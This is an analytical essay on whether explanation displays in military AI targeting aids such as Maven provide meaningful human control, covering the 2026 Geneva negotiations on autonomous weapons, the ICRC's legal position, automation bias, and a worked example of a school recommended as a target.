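# Whether explanation displays can satisfy meaningful human control over targeting

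## Targeting aids, explanation displays and the meaning of human control

A targeting aid is an AI system that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person to approve or reject. Military writers usually call it an AI decision-support system. The best documented is the Maven Smart System, which the American software company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense and which NATO allies also use. US forces relied on it in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a review of reported cases, found that Ukrainian and Israeli forces use targeting aids too.

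Armed forces that use targeting aids say that a person still decides. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026). It is less clear how much that decision means when the person making it has little time and did not find the target. One proposed remedy is an explanation display, the part of the interface that shows why the system made a recommendation, through source data, a highlighted image, a confidence score or a written rationale. Proponents argue that reviewers who can see the reasons can judge them, so their approval reflects real human judgement. Whether this is true depends on what human control over force requires and on what reviewers actually do with the reasons they see.

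### From sensor data to a strike

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying and listing targets, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Targeting aids are used mostly in the last three.

Targeting starts with more data than any staff can look at. The Maven system at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Such sources range from drone video and satellite radar to signals intelligence. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery.

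Computer-vision models therefore search the imagery first, looking for objects such as missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and ships. A yellow box appears on the screen around each possible target. Blue boxes mark zones that forces must not strike, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues.

People then review the detections. In the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, a targeting officer describes how the army's XVIII Airborne Corps does this. Analysts accept or reject the detections, and their answers are also used to improve the models. The staff check the accepted detections against three documents that the commander approved beforehand: a list of the most valuable kinds of target, a set of standards for selecting targets, and a matrix that guides how to attack them. A detection that passes becomes a nominated target and enters a digital queue, where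 it receives a priority.

Next the software helps match the target with a weapon. In the Defense Department's public demonstrations, a user compares the available strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes the corps's version, in which the request goes up the chain of command for approval and analysts examine the damage afterwards.

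An explanation display can appear at any stage of human review, but reviewers at each stage need different information. An analyst checking an object that the software has marked with a yellow box wants to know why it was identified as a launcher. The officer who vets the nomination wants to know how recent the evidence is and why this launcher matters. A commander has to weigh who else is nearby, and may want to know why one weapon ranked first. A display that serves the analyst well may never reach the commander, who sees a target that other people have already approved.

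In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that an early Maven model detected a nearby vehicle that American personnel had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore an arm off a third, Barakat, who told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. On this account, the model correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander needed to know who was in it, and an explanation of why the model recognised a vehicle would not have shown that.

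Some aids nominate people, using records rather than pictures. Skynet, a program of the US National Security Agency, reportedly analysed phone metadata from Pakistan for patterns of travel and contact and scored each person, with high scores for suspected terrorist couriers. Reviewers who doubt a yellow box around a truck can look at the truck, but they have nothing comparable to look at when they doubt a score, so they depend much more on what the display offers.

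All of this happens under time pressure. Using Maven, about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. Army leaders hope for 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people split those decisions evenly and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each one. The journalist Katrina Manson, whose reporting GZERO Media (2026) summarises, puts Maven's capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models and 5,000 after. She warns that the ability to cross-check is declining as the pace rises.

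### Kinds of explanation display

Take a truck that the software has flagged as a missile launcher. Its reviewer might see any of the following.

| Kind of display | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Confidence score | "Missile launcher: 87%" |
| Highlighted image region | A heat map over the long tube behind the cab |
| List of source data | A drone image from 14:10, a radio intercept from the same area, an analyst's report from the day before |
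| Similar past cases | Three earlier images of trucks that analysts confirmed as launchers |
| What would change the answer | "Without the tube, the classification would be: fuel truck" |
| Written rationale | "The vehicle has the length of a known launcher and left a missile depot at dawn" |

These displays give a reviewer different kinds of information. A confidence score gives a degree of certainty but no reason for it, and Skynet's scores were close to this. A yellow box is little better, because it shows where the software found something but not what in the image led to the label. A heat map is meant to show that. Similar cases and "what would change the answer" help a reviewer see where the model's boundaries between labels are, which is useful if the truck in question is near one.

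Source data, by contrast, lets the reviewer weigh the evidence directly, without relying on the model. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, used a replica of a real targeting aid with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to a reader's comment on his post, the strike scenarios came with three points of source data. However, a reviewer given a list of sources sees only what a person or program included.

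Now that these systems include language models, they can easily produce written rationales. Palantir's demonstrations show an analyst asking an AI assistant questions in ordinary language and receiving information and proposed courses of action. A former technology chief of the Maven programme told Manson that such models can help analysts interpret what an adversary intends. A claim about intent goes much further than "this is a launcher" and is harder to check against a picture.

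Explainability is the degree to which a given person can understand the reasons for a system's output, whereas traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards what data, settings and decisions led to that output. An investigator with full logs and several weeks may be able to trace a strike completely, even if the officer who approved it understood none of the reasons for the system's output.

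### Targeting aids and autonomous weapons

A person using a targeting aid approves each target, whereas a person using an autonomous weapon system decides beforehand what kind of object it may attack, and perhaps where and for how long, and the machine then finds the particular targets. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, quoted in Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy*, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". Schraagen points out that the Phalanx and Goalkeeper systems, developed in the 1970s to defend ships automatically against incoming threats, fit this definition without using AI.

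Blanchard and Bruun note that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it. When a targeting aid makes the same mistake, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons have therefore concentrated on limits that people set in advance and on ways to intervene or shut the weapon down. For targeting aids, the safeguard is a reviewer who can challenge, correct or disregard the output. An explanation display has an obvious use in that review. With an autonomous weapon, there may be nobody reading a screen between target selection and attack, so explanation has to come earlier, when a commander learns what the weapon is likely to do.

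The main international talks, which states hold in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, concern autonomous weapons, while most explanation displays are part of targeting aids. It is reasonable to apply terms from the Geneva talks to these displays, since both debates concern what a human role must include. But a state could accept a Geneva text in full and still deny that the text covers its targeting aids.

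The boundary also moves in practice. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system does. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that users can automate enough elements of Palantir's platform that an operator approves a target and the software completes the link from sensor to weapon. In one example from the company, the platform sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. A person still approves the target, but the steps at which someone else might once have noticed an error are gone, so catching errors depends more on that approval.

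### Rival wordings for human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the British campaign group Article 36. In 2013 the UK government was promising that weapons would always remain under human control, while a 2011 military doctrine note had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that the promise was too weak, because a human sets some parameters of any mission and that alone is clearly not enough. The group called for human control over each individual attack, which would require adequate information, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. The information would cover the context of the target area, the mission's objectives, the weapon's effects, and "information on why any specific object has been suggested" as a target. The original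 standard therefore included something like an explanation display among its several requirements.

Three years later, Article 36 (2016) made the idea more specific, writing that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Its elements of control now included technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, where transparent means that practical users can understand how it works. Human Rights Watch (2016) defined fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The phrase lost precision as it spread. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people had dropped the words "over individual attacks", so it was no longer clear whether they wanted control over a weapon, its critical functions or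 each attack. The original version fits a targeting aid best, since each nomination requires a decision about a particular attack. Here the standard means that people must understand, limit and answer for a use of force well enough for it to count as theirs.

US Directive 3000.09 calls for weapons that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...", rather than "meaningful human control". Judgement is a looser requirement than control, because a commander can exercise it before launch and then have no further influence on what happens. "Appropriate" lets the level vary with the weapon and the mission. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the United States has criticised "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous. Article 36 answered this kind of criticism by arguing that any adjective, including "appropriate",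 is vague until states define what control consists of. It still preferred "meaningful", partly because the word is general and does not shift with context.

The December 2025 draft in Geneva uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which keeps both nouns and follows the American position on the adjective, "context-appropriate". That adjective affects who needs an explanation display. If control has a fixed minimum that includes understanding why the system picked a target, every reviewer needs some explanation. If the human role varies with circumstances, a state can argue that a crew facing incoming missiles needs none and a staff planning a strike in a city needs a great deal.

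In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two minimum conditions for meaningful human control. According to Liu and Xu, they started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. The tracking condition requires the whole arrangement of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons for and against acting, for example by changing what it does when civilians arrive. The tracing condition requires that the outcome lead back to at least one person who understood what the system could do and knew that they would bear responsibility. An explanation display might help with tracing by giving the approver that understanding. It can do less for tracking, because if the model doesn't account for civilians, a good display may reveal the omission, but someone still has to act on it.

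### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes it as over-reliance on algorithmic recommendations. Overtrust means relying on a system more than its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. The two overlap, but a reviewer can check diligently and still overtrust a system, for instance by assuming that a model is as accurate in fog as it was in clear weather. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is as good as a person's or better.

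The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's correct recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones. Suppose a targeting aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are correct. A reviewer who approves them all is right 90 times but has an error-catching rate (the share of wrong recommendations rejected) of zero. A more cautious reviewer rejects all ten wrong recommendations and ten correct ones, but approves 90 instead of 80 once an explanation display is added. If the ten extra approvals are the correct recommendations, reliance is now perfect, but if they are the wrong ones, the error-catching rate has fallen from 100 per cent to zero. Approvals rise by the same amount either way, so a finding that soldiers trust a system more once it shows its reasons does not show whether they control it better.

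An explanation display is necessary for human control over targeting if no approval without one can count as control, and sufficient if every approval with one does. It is helpful if reviewers catch more wrong recommendations with it than without it, without rejecting too many sound ones, and harmful if they catch fewer. More than one of these can be true, and the answer for an analyst with an image and ten minutes may not hold for a commander with a summary and one minute.

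## Explainability in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

In 2023 the states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons instructed a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group works by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 states parties can block a sentence. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of comments. Delegations argued over the passage containing the word "explainable" in version after version.

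Much of the argument was about international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL requires forces to attack only military targets (distinction), to refrain from attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage (proportionality), and to take precautions to spare civilians. These rules don't mention explanation, and delegations disagreed about whether the group should add it.

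The fullest record of the group's final week is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a series of session transcripts produced by speech-recognition software. The UN warns that they are not official records, and many statements reached the software through interpreters. At one point, the speaker for the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots is introduced as the representative of "Slovakia, Robert", apparently a transcription error. The transcripts are good evidence of what a delegation argued but weaker evidence of its exact words.

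### The drafts up to August 2026

Earlier versions of the rolling text called for a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, dropped this provision but kept three similar measures. States should make sure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, by testing it in realistic simulations and training those who command and operate it. They should also provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and take measures against automation bias "as much as possible".

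None of these amounts to an explanation display. In the December draft, understanding comes from tests and training. An interface can be understandable because the operator can read the map, see where the weapon is and find the control that shuts it down, even if the screen doesn't show why the weapon selected one vehicle over another. The draft lists interfaces among its measures for responsibility and accountability, not among its ways to ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control. Those ways include a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, area and duration, and the ability to deactivate the weapon.

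The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots nevertheless welcomed the interface paragraph in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in March, while insisting that there can be no meaningful accountability without meaningful human control.

The disarmament office UNODA (2026) lists two further versions from that summer, a rolling text of 5 June and a draft final report of 7 July. The four concepts were back by July. In den Bosch circulated more suggestions in August. Under his wording of paragraph 40(c), states should ensure that a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets predictably and reliably, and that its functioning and effects are predictable, explainable and traceable. He also removed the qualifier "adequate", which he considered ambiguous. Several delegations spent the following weeks trying to have it restored.

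### Why some states wanted the word

Pakistan gave the most developed defence on 2 September. Another paragraph of the draft required people to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that its use would comply with IHL. Pakistan argued that nobody can determine this unless they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour (predictability), and that the determination means little unless the weapon behaves that way consistently (reliability). Later paragraphs required individual accountability and effective investigations, which Pakistan argued are impossible without traceability and explainability. It called the four concepts the "load-bearing connection" between human judgement and accountability.

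Suppose a commander releases a weapon that searches ten square kilometres for two hours and attacks radar vehicles. Before the release, the commander needs to know what the weapon will do if a fuel truck drives through the area, and whether it will do the same every time. If the weapon then hits a fuel truck, an investigator needs the stored images and settings, and some account of why the software mistook the truck for a radar vehicle. Under Pakistan's argument, explainability matters at this later stage. Pakistan also said that all four concepts were conditions for any human judgement about effects, but in its detailed reasoning it gave only predictability and reliability a role before the attack.

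Brazil divided the concepts in the same way. It derived predictability and reliability from the IHL requirement to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, and based explainability and traceability on accountability. An explanation display is meant for someone who has not yet decided, so a state could argue strongly for "explainable" on accountability grounds without having a view on whether an officer needs to see reasons on a screen.

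Other delegations gave explanation a role before or during use. Italy argued that understanding how a system reaches an outcome helps its developers and users find its biases, and that explainability helps prevent unintended engagements. Mexico described predictability, explainability and traceability as foundations of both meaningful human control and accountability, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's session. The International Committee of the Red Cross called all four terms "bridging concepts" that help users anticipate and limit a weapon's effects. Chile, Spain and Peru defended the terms as essential for complying with IHL, but they did not say how an explanation would lead to compliance.

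### Definitions and existing law

Russia said that it did not understand what the terms meant or how anyone would apply them. It offered to work on definitions but would not accept mentioning the terms without them. The United Arab Emirates also said that no agreed technical or legal definition existed, and warned against treating the concepts as absolute requirements. Although it objected to the terms, it still wanted weapons to operate in a well-understood and predictable way, so that those in charge could make informed decisions.

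India could accept "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", because it could not tell what they would mean for a weapon's design. China wanted to delete every term in the paragraph except "reliable", citing sovereignty and differing national circumstances.

The University of Nottingham, which took part as an observer, offered definitions the next day. It defined explainability as understanding a weapon's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. It pointed out that AI and robotics specialists already use all four terms, and that some of them appear in binding law. This answers the complaint that "explainability" has no meaning, but leaves open who has to understand the weapon and how well, which determines what a display would need to show.

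According to the transcript, the United States objected that there should be no "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system", because IHL contains no such norm. It proposed that states should, as appropriate, test and evaluate a weapon's reliability to ensure that people can understand its capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, and use it in compliance with the rules on attack. Understanding would then be a means to a lawful attack. Israel said it was unclear what standards "explainable" and "traceable" set or how they related to IHL, and asked to delete both terms.

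Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, replied that predictability is already implicit in the law, even though no treaty lists it. Nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage, or take sensible precautions, it argued, without being able to foresee the effects of an attack. The argument is convincing for predictability but weaker for explainability, since a commander may know from test results what a weapon will do without knowing why.

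Ireland's answer covers explainability better. Ireland called IHL a floor, not a ceiling, and noted that the convention's own protocol on mines and booby traps contains technical design specifications that general IHL does not prescribe. But this argument could persuade only states willing to go beyond existing law, and the United States had said that parts of the draft already exceeded the group's mandate.

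### Searching for a compromise

France welcomed the return of the four concepts but thought that total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary for weapons that use machine learning. It proposed the wording "adequately predictable, explainable and traceable". Singapore, Japan and Australia supported a qualifier of this kind. Australia added that "adequately" should mean enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that the weapon's functioning and effects comply with IHL. This test usefully ties the amount of explanation to a decision that someone has to make, but it leaves each state to judge whether its own weapons pass. Norway thought a qualifier was unnecessary because no good-faith reader would take the paragraph to demand certainty, but it was prepared to accept one.

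The United Kingdom was the most specific delegation on explainability and came closest to describing an explanation display. It wanted a weapon's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to those making decisions about its development and use. This wording specifies who should be able to get an explanation, and "outputs" can include a particular result as well as the weapon's general conduct. But a state could interpret the wording as allowing it to brief only its engineers and senior commanders and show the operator nothing.

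The UK also preferred to drop "traceable" because it considered traceability closely related to explainability. However, traceability mainly helps investigators, while explainability can help the person making the decision.

Utrecht University suggested that the contested subparagraph could be replaced by spreading its substance over the rest of the text. The prohibition on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate already addressed predictability, and the provisions on testing and biased data addressed reliability. The draft also addressed explainability wherever it called for people to understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. Traceability was the least represented, so Utrecht proposed adding a sentence that states should keep records, such as operational logs, that let them review how a weapon functioned.

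This approach preserves traceability well, but the only part of explainability it preserves is general knowledge of the weapon. An operator can learn in training that a system confuses fuel trucks with launchers in poor light and still not know why it has just selected a particular truck.

The table shows what some of the delegations wanted for each word on 2 September, and what the chair did the next day.

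| | Predictable | Reliable | Traceable | Explainable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pakistan | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| France | "Adequately" | Keep | "Adequately" | "Adequately" |
| United Kingdom | "Sufficiently" | Keep | Preferably drop | Keep |
| India | With a qualifier | With a qualifier | Not in this form | Not in this form |
| Israel | With a qualifier | Keep | Delete | Delete |
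| China | Delete | Keep | Delete | Delete |
| Chair's revision, 3 September | Kept | "Adequately" | Kept | Deleted |

### The revision of 3 September

In den Bosch introduced the revised draft on the morning of 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that he had clarified what the disputed concepts meant and required in this context. He did not mention in that introduction that "explainable" had been removed. It was a curious word to cut, because India, Israel and China had objected just as much to "traceable", and the UK had been willing to give up "traceable" but wanted to build the sentence around "explainable".

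He also changed the opening of the paragraph, which had said that states were to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects. Under the new wording, states were to ensure that these "can be understood". He explained that understanding itself is difficult to ensure, which is true, but the change moves the requirement from the person to the weapon. A display of clear reasons would help meet the new wording even if the officer using it approved every target without reading them.

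Delegations reacted that afternoon, in a session for which there is also a United Nations transcript. Chile was concerned that explainability was no longer listed with the other concepts. Pakistan and Austria regretted its deletion, and Peru wanted it back if others were going to reopen the paragraph. Stop Killer Robots did not see why it had been removed, since it had always been part of the package for ensuring that people understand how these weapons function. None of them made its return a condition for joining consensus. Chile said it would join, and Pakistan focused on keeping "predictable" and "traceable", for which it would consider any qualifier. More delegations that day regretted the deletion of a different paragraph, on manufacturing and stockpiling weapons that cannot be used lawfully.

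The United States still preferred to delete the whole subparagraph but was willing to keep working on the concepts. Israel supported deletion and now singled out "traceable". With a day left, In den Bosch set the paragraph aside for further work.

Automation bias was much less contentious, and no delegation opposed acting against it. The United States regarded it as a personnel problem and wanted to move it to the paragraph on accountability, which the UK found helpful. Ukraine wanted "must" instead of "should" because it saw reducing bias as part of the precautions that IHL already requires. On 3 September the UK, Switzerland and Belgium worried that the words "as feasible" weakened the measure, and the chair removed them pending agreement on the rest.

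Delegations did not discuss how explanation and automation bias affect each other in either day's debate on these paragraphs. Italy came closest when it said that explainability helps people find unintended biases, but it meant biases in the system. The drafts treated explanation and automation bias as separate matters, each with its own measure. But a persuasive explanation might lead an operator to check less, so a state could undermine the measure on automation bias by carrying out the one on explanation.

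### The adopted report and the Review Conference

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on the night of 4 September (Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026). In den Bosch summarised it the following week for the committee preparing the convention's Review Conference. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said that the report's risk-mitigation measures rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". The weaker verb of 3 September therefore remained. He did not name predictability, traceability, interfaces or automation bias in his summary.

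The report may differ from the draft of 3 September on those four points, because delegations kept changing the text until the end. In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Turkey refers to the paragraph on legal reviews as paragraph 37, though it had been paragraph 38 the day before. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

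The description of the human role also changed, from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the December draft to "control and human judgement" in the chair's August suggestions. According to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 1 September, Israel welcomed the change because people could easily read the older phrase as meaning ongoing human control over a weapon's operation. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate. Canada preferred the old order but could accept the new one. Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

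Israel's reason for preferring this word order matters more for explanation displays than the order itself. If people can exercise all the necessary judgement before activation, planners and commanders need to understand the weapon at that point, and a display that gives reasons during the attack is optional.

The report recommended that the Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026, endorse the set of elements and decide by consensus how the group's work might continue. Before the conference, states disagreed sharply about how to continue. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and said that another round of deliberation would solve nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Turkey had already stated that the work should not become the basis of a legally binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots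 (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties, but a single objection can block a decision.

### Explanation as one condition among several

Pakistan, Mexico, Australia and the UK all treated explanation as a condition of human judgement or control in some form, though only Australia and the UK tied it clearly to the people making decisions. No delegation treated it as sufficient. Pakistan's argument rules that out, since it gave each of the four concepts a separate purpose. Even with an excellent explanation of an unreliable weapon, a commander would be unable to anticipate what it will do next. Stop Killer Robots, which wanted strong rules on explainability, described understanding as one core component of meaningful human control and limits on the weapon's operation and effects as another. The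 UK also paired human judgement with practical control measures that put it into effect.

The United States and the Emirates both proposed wording that included understanding, and the opponents did not argue that people can use these weapons lawfully without understanding them. The two states disagreed with Pakistan about whether explanation should be a separate requirement, and whether testing and training already give commanders the understanding they need.

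The December draft covered autonomous weapons, so it did not apply to software that only nominates targets. On 4 September, however, In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that whether the elements apply depends on a system's capability, regardless of its purpose or primary function. On that reading, the elements might apply to a Patriot battery even in manual mode, because it can also engage targets automatically.

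## The Red Cross view: review as a legal judgement by a person

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a neutral humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect and assist people affected by armed conflict. It wanted the Geneva text to require explainability, but its case for human control starts from the simpler point that only the people who use software, not the software itself, can comply with IHL or violate it. In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, such as estimating how many civilians a strike would harm, but holds that a person must still determine whether the attack is lawful and answer for that determination. An explanation display is therefore useful to the extent that it helps someone make a legal judgement.

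The ICRC held to this during the Review Conference. In the headline of its 18 November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), it warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. In *ICRC president* (2026), a statement to the UN Security Council six days later, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, extended the demand to any technology or method of war. The extended demand is broad enough to include targeting aids, which the ICRC treats very differently from autonomous weapons.

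### What the ICRC asks of weapons and of targeting aids

The ICRC wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026; current version dated December 2025) proposes a ban on those designed or used to attack people, and on those whose functioning and effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC would restrict all other autonomous weapons.

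The ICRC bases its argument against unexplainable weapons on existing IHL, which prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. It argues that activating an opaque system is "tantamount to blind firing" if users can't tell what it will attack. Its main worries are machine-learning systems that change after activation and swarms whose behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. A weapon that is lawful in general can raise the same problem in a particular place if the commander doesn't know what else in the area might trigger it.

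Most of this concerns prediction. The ICRC position paper's best argument for adding explanation is a comparison with guided bombs. A commander needs to know whether a bomb follows GPS or a laser, because an enemy can mislead GPS with false satellite signals and block a laser with smoke. Good results on a clear test range would not reveal either weakness. Likewise, someone who knows how an autonomous weapon's sensors work can tell when darkness, weather or deception makes its past performance a poor guide. But people can learn this in training, without an explanation display.

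The position paper excludes targeting aids. The ICRC deals with them in an annex to its submission, which contains 16 preliminary recommendations but does not call for a ban on aids that nobody can explain. The ICRC explicitly rules out only two uses, which are nuclear command and control, and feeding recommendations directly into weapons that attack people autonomously. It also sees possible benefits for civilians, for instance from tools that track where they are or recognise protected emblems.

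The ICRC is worried about how decision-support systems affect the person using them. According to its *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, these systems do not make decisions but often significantly influence them. Zhou and Greipl (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, a post on the ICRC's blog, argue that the way these systems function challenges people's ability to exercise judgement at all. In its submission, the ICRC says that a person under stress is likely to become a "human rubber stamp", launching an attack based solely on the system's output.

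The ICRC's remedies include an explanation display. It recommends that developers build interfaces that let users challenge the output and that present information without overwhelming them. Users should be able to understand how inputs lead to outputs, how the algorithms work, how much weight the system gives to its datasets and how current the data is. These aims can conflict, because a screen that shows all of this may overwhelm users.

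The ICRC writes that developers *should* provide such an interface, but that users *must* assess information from all sources reasonably available and must not rely on the aid's output as the sole basis for a legal assessment. It uses "must" for the duty that IHL already imposes, and a reviewer can fail in that duty even with an excellent display.

### The reviewer's duties

The reviewer's duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 assigns several of them to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In its position paper, the ICRC pairs each duty with a rule from its study of customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

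| Duty | Additional Protocol I | ICRC customary rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | Article 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 |
| In case of doubt, treat a person or a normally civilian object as civilian | Articles 50(1) and 52(3) | 6 and 10, with a qualification |
| Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | 14 and 18 |
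| Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive | Article 57(2)(b) | 19 |

The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not parties to the protocol. The United States and Israel are among the best-documented users of targeting aids, so the customary column matters a good deal. It reflects the ICRC's reading of state practice, which a government can dispute rule by rule. The qualification concerns the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt, which the ICRC attributes to the protocol itself. More generally, the ICRC says that someone must assess whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack. A state outside the protocol could accept that requirement and still deny that it has to start by presuming civilian status.

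"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances, including military ones. The law therefore does not require certainty, and it requires less of a crew under fire than of a staff with a day to plan.

### A school recommended as a command post

Suppose that at 09:00 a targeting aid recommends a three-storey school in a town as an enemy battalion's command post. The display shows three pieces of source data:

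- a radio bearing from 06:20, which places a transmitter that the battalion used last week within 150 metres of the school
- a drone image from 07:05, with two antennas on the roof and four military vehicles in the yard
- an informant's report, two days old, that officers were meeting on the ground floor.

*Verifying the target.* A building is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school can usually meet this test only through its location, purpose or use. The display gives the reviewer evidence of military use, but it does not show whether the transmitter was inside the school or across the street, whether the officers are still there two hours after the image was taken, or whether the three items of evidence are independent.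 If the informant's report led the software to search that street, and the software then misclassified ordinary antennas as military, the items support each other less than they seem to. The ICRC warns that when several systems contribute to one decision, an error in one can cascade through the whole process.

The reviewer should ask for a second radio bearing and a new drone pass, and find out how the informant knew. They should also ask for evidence against the recommendation, which a display built to justify it may leave out.

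*Resolving doubt.* The protocol names schools among the objects that a reviewer must presume to be civilian in case of doubt. The display lets the reviewer look for innocent explanations. Perhaps a local emergency service uses the antennas, or drivers have parked in the yard to hide from aircraft and the building itself is empty. But the display cannot show how much doubt is left. Even a score of 91 per cent would only measure the model's confidence given the data it had, and would not account for sources that nobody had consulted. The ICRC argues that classifying people and objects requires judgements about context and values that are hard to reduce to a formula. The reviewer has to test the innocent explanations, with help from people who know the town. If a serious doubt remains and there is no time to resolve it, the reviewer must presume that the building is civilian, and the attack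 does not go ahead.

*Weighing the harm.* The display is weakest here because none of its three items is about civilians. The drone image may show no civilians in the yard, but it was taken at 07:05 and gives no information about families sheltering in the basement, the flats next door, or a water main under the street that supplies a hospital. The ICRC counts indirect effects, such as the hospital losing its water, if they are reasonably foreseeable. The display also doesn't show the military advantage that the harm must be weighed against. Destroying a headquarters that is directing today's fighting may offer a large advantage, while destroying an office that handles leave requests offers little, and antennas don't distinguish the two because both buildings have them.

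The reviewer therefore needs to know how people use the building and the street over a whole day, what the proposed weapon would do to the surroundings, and what the enemy battalion would lose. If the harm looks avoidable or too great, a smaller weapon, a different hour, a warning or another target might reduce it. The rules on precautions may require one of these.

An aid can supply some of this information. But Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, argues that these systems change what decision-makers can anticipate and compare before an attack, even though the legal rules stay the same. If a water main is missing from the data, decision-makers may never discuss it. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for a commission on military AI launched by the Dutch government, fears that aids will reduce the weighing to computation. She gives the example of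 the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a threshold for the number of civilian casualties that a force expects from a strike. A display that reads "expected civilian casualties: 4; limit: 5" would fully explain the system's output but leave open whether four deaths are excessive for this particular headquarters.

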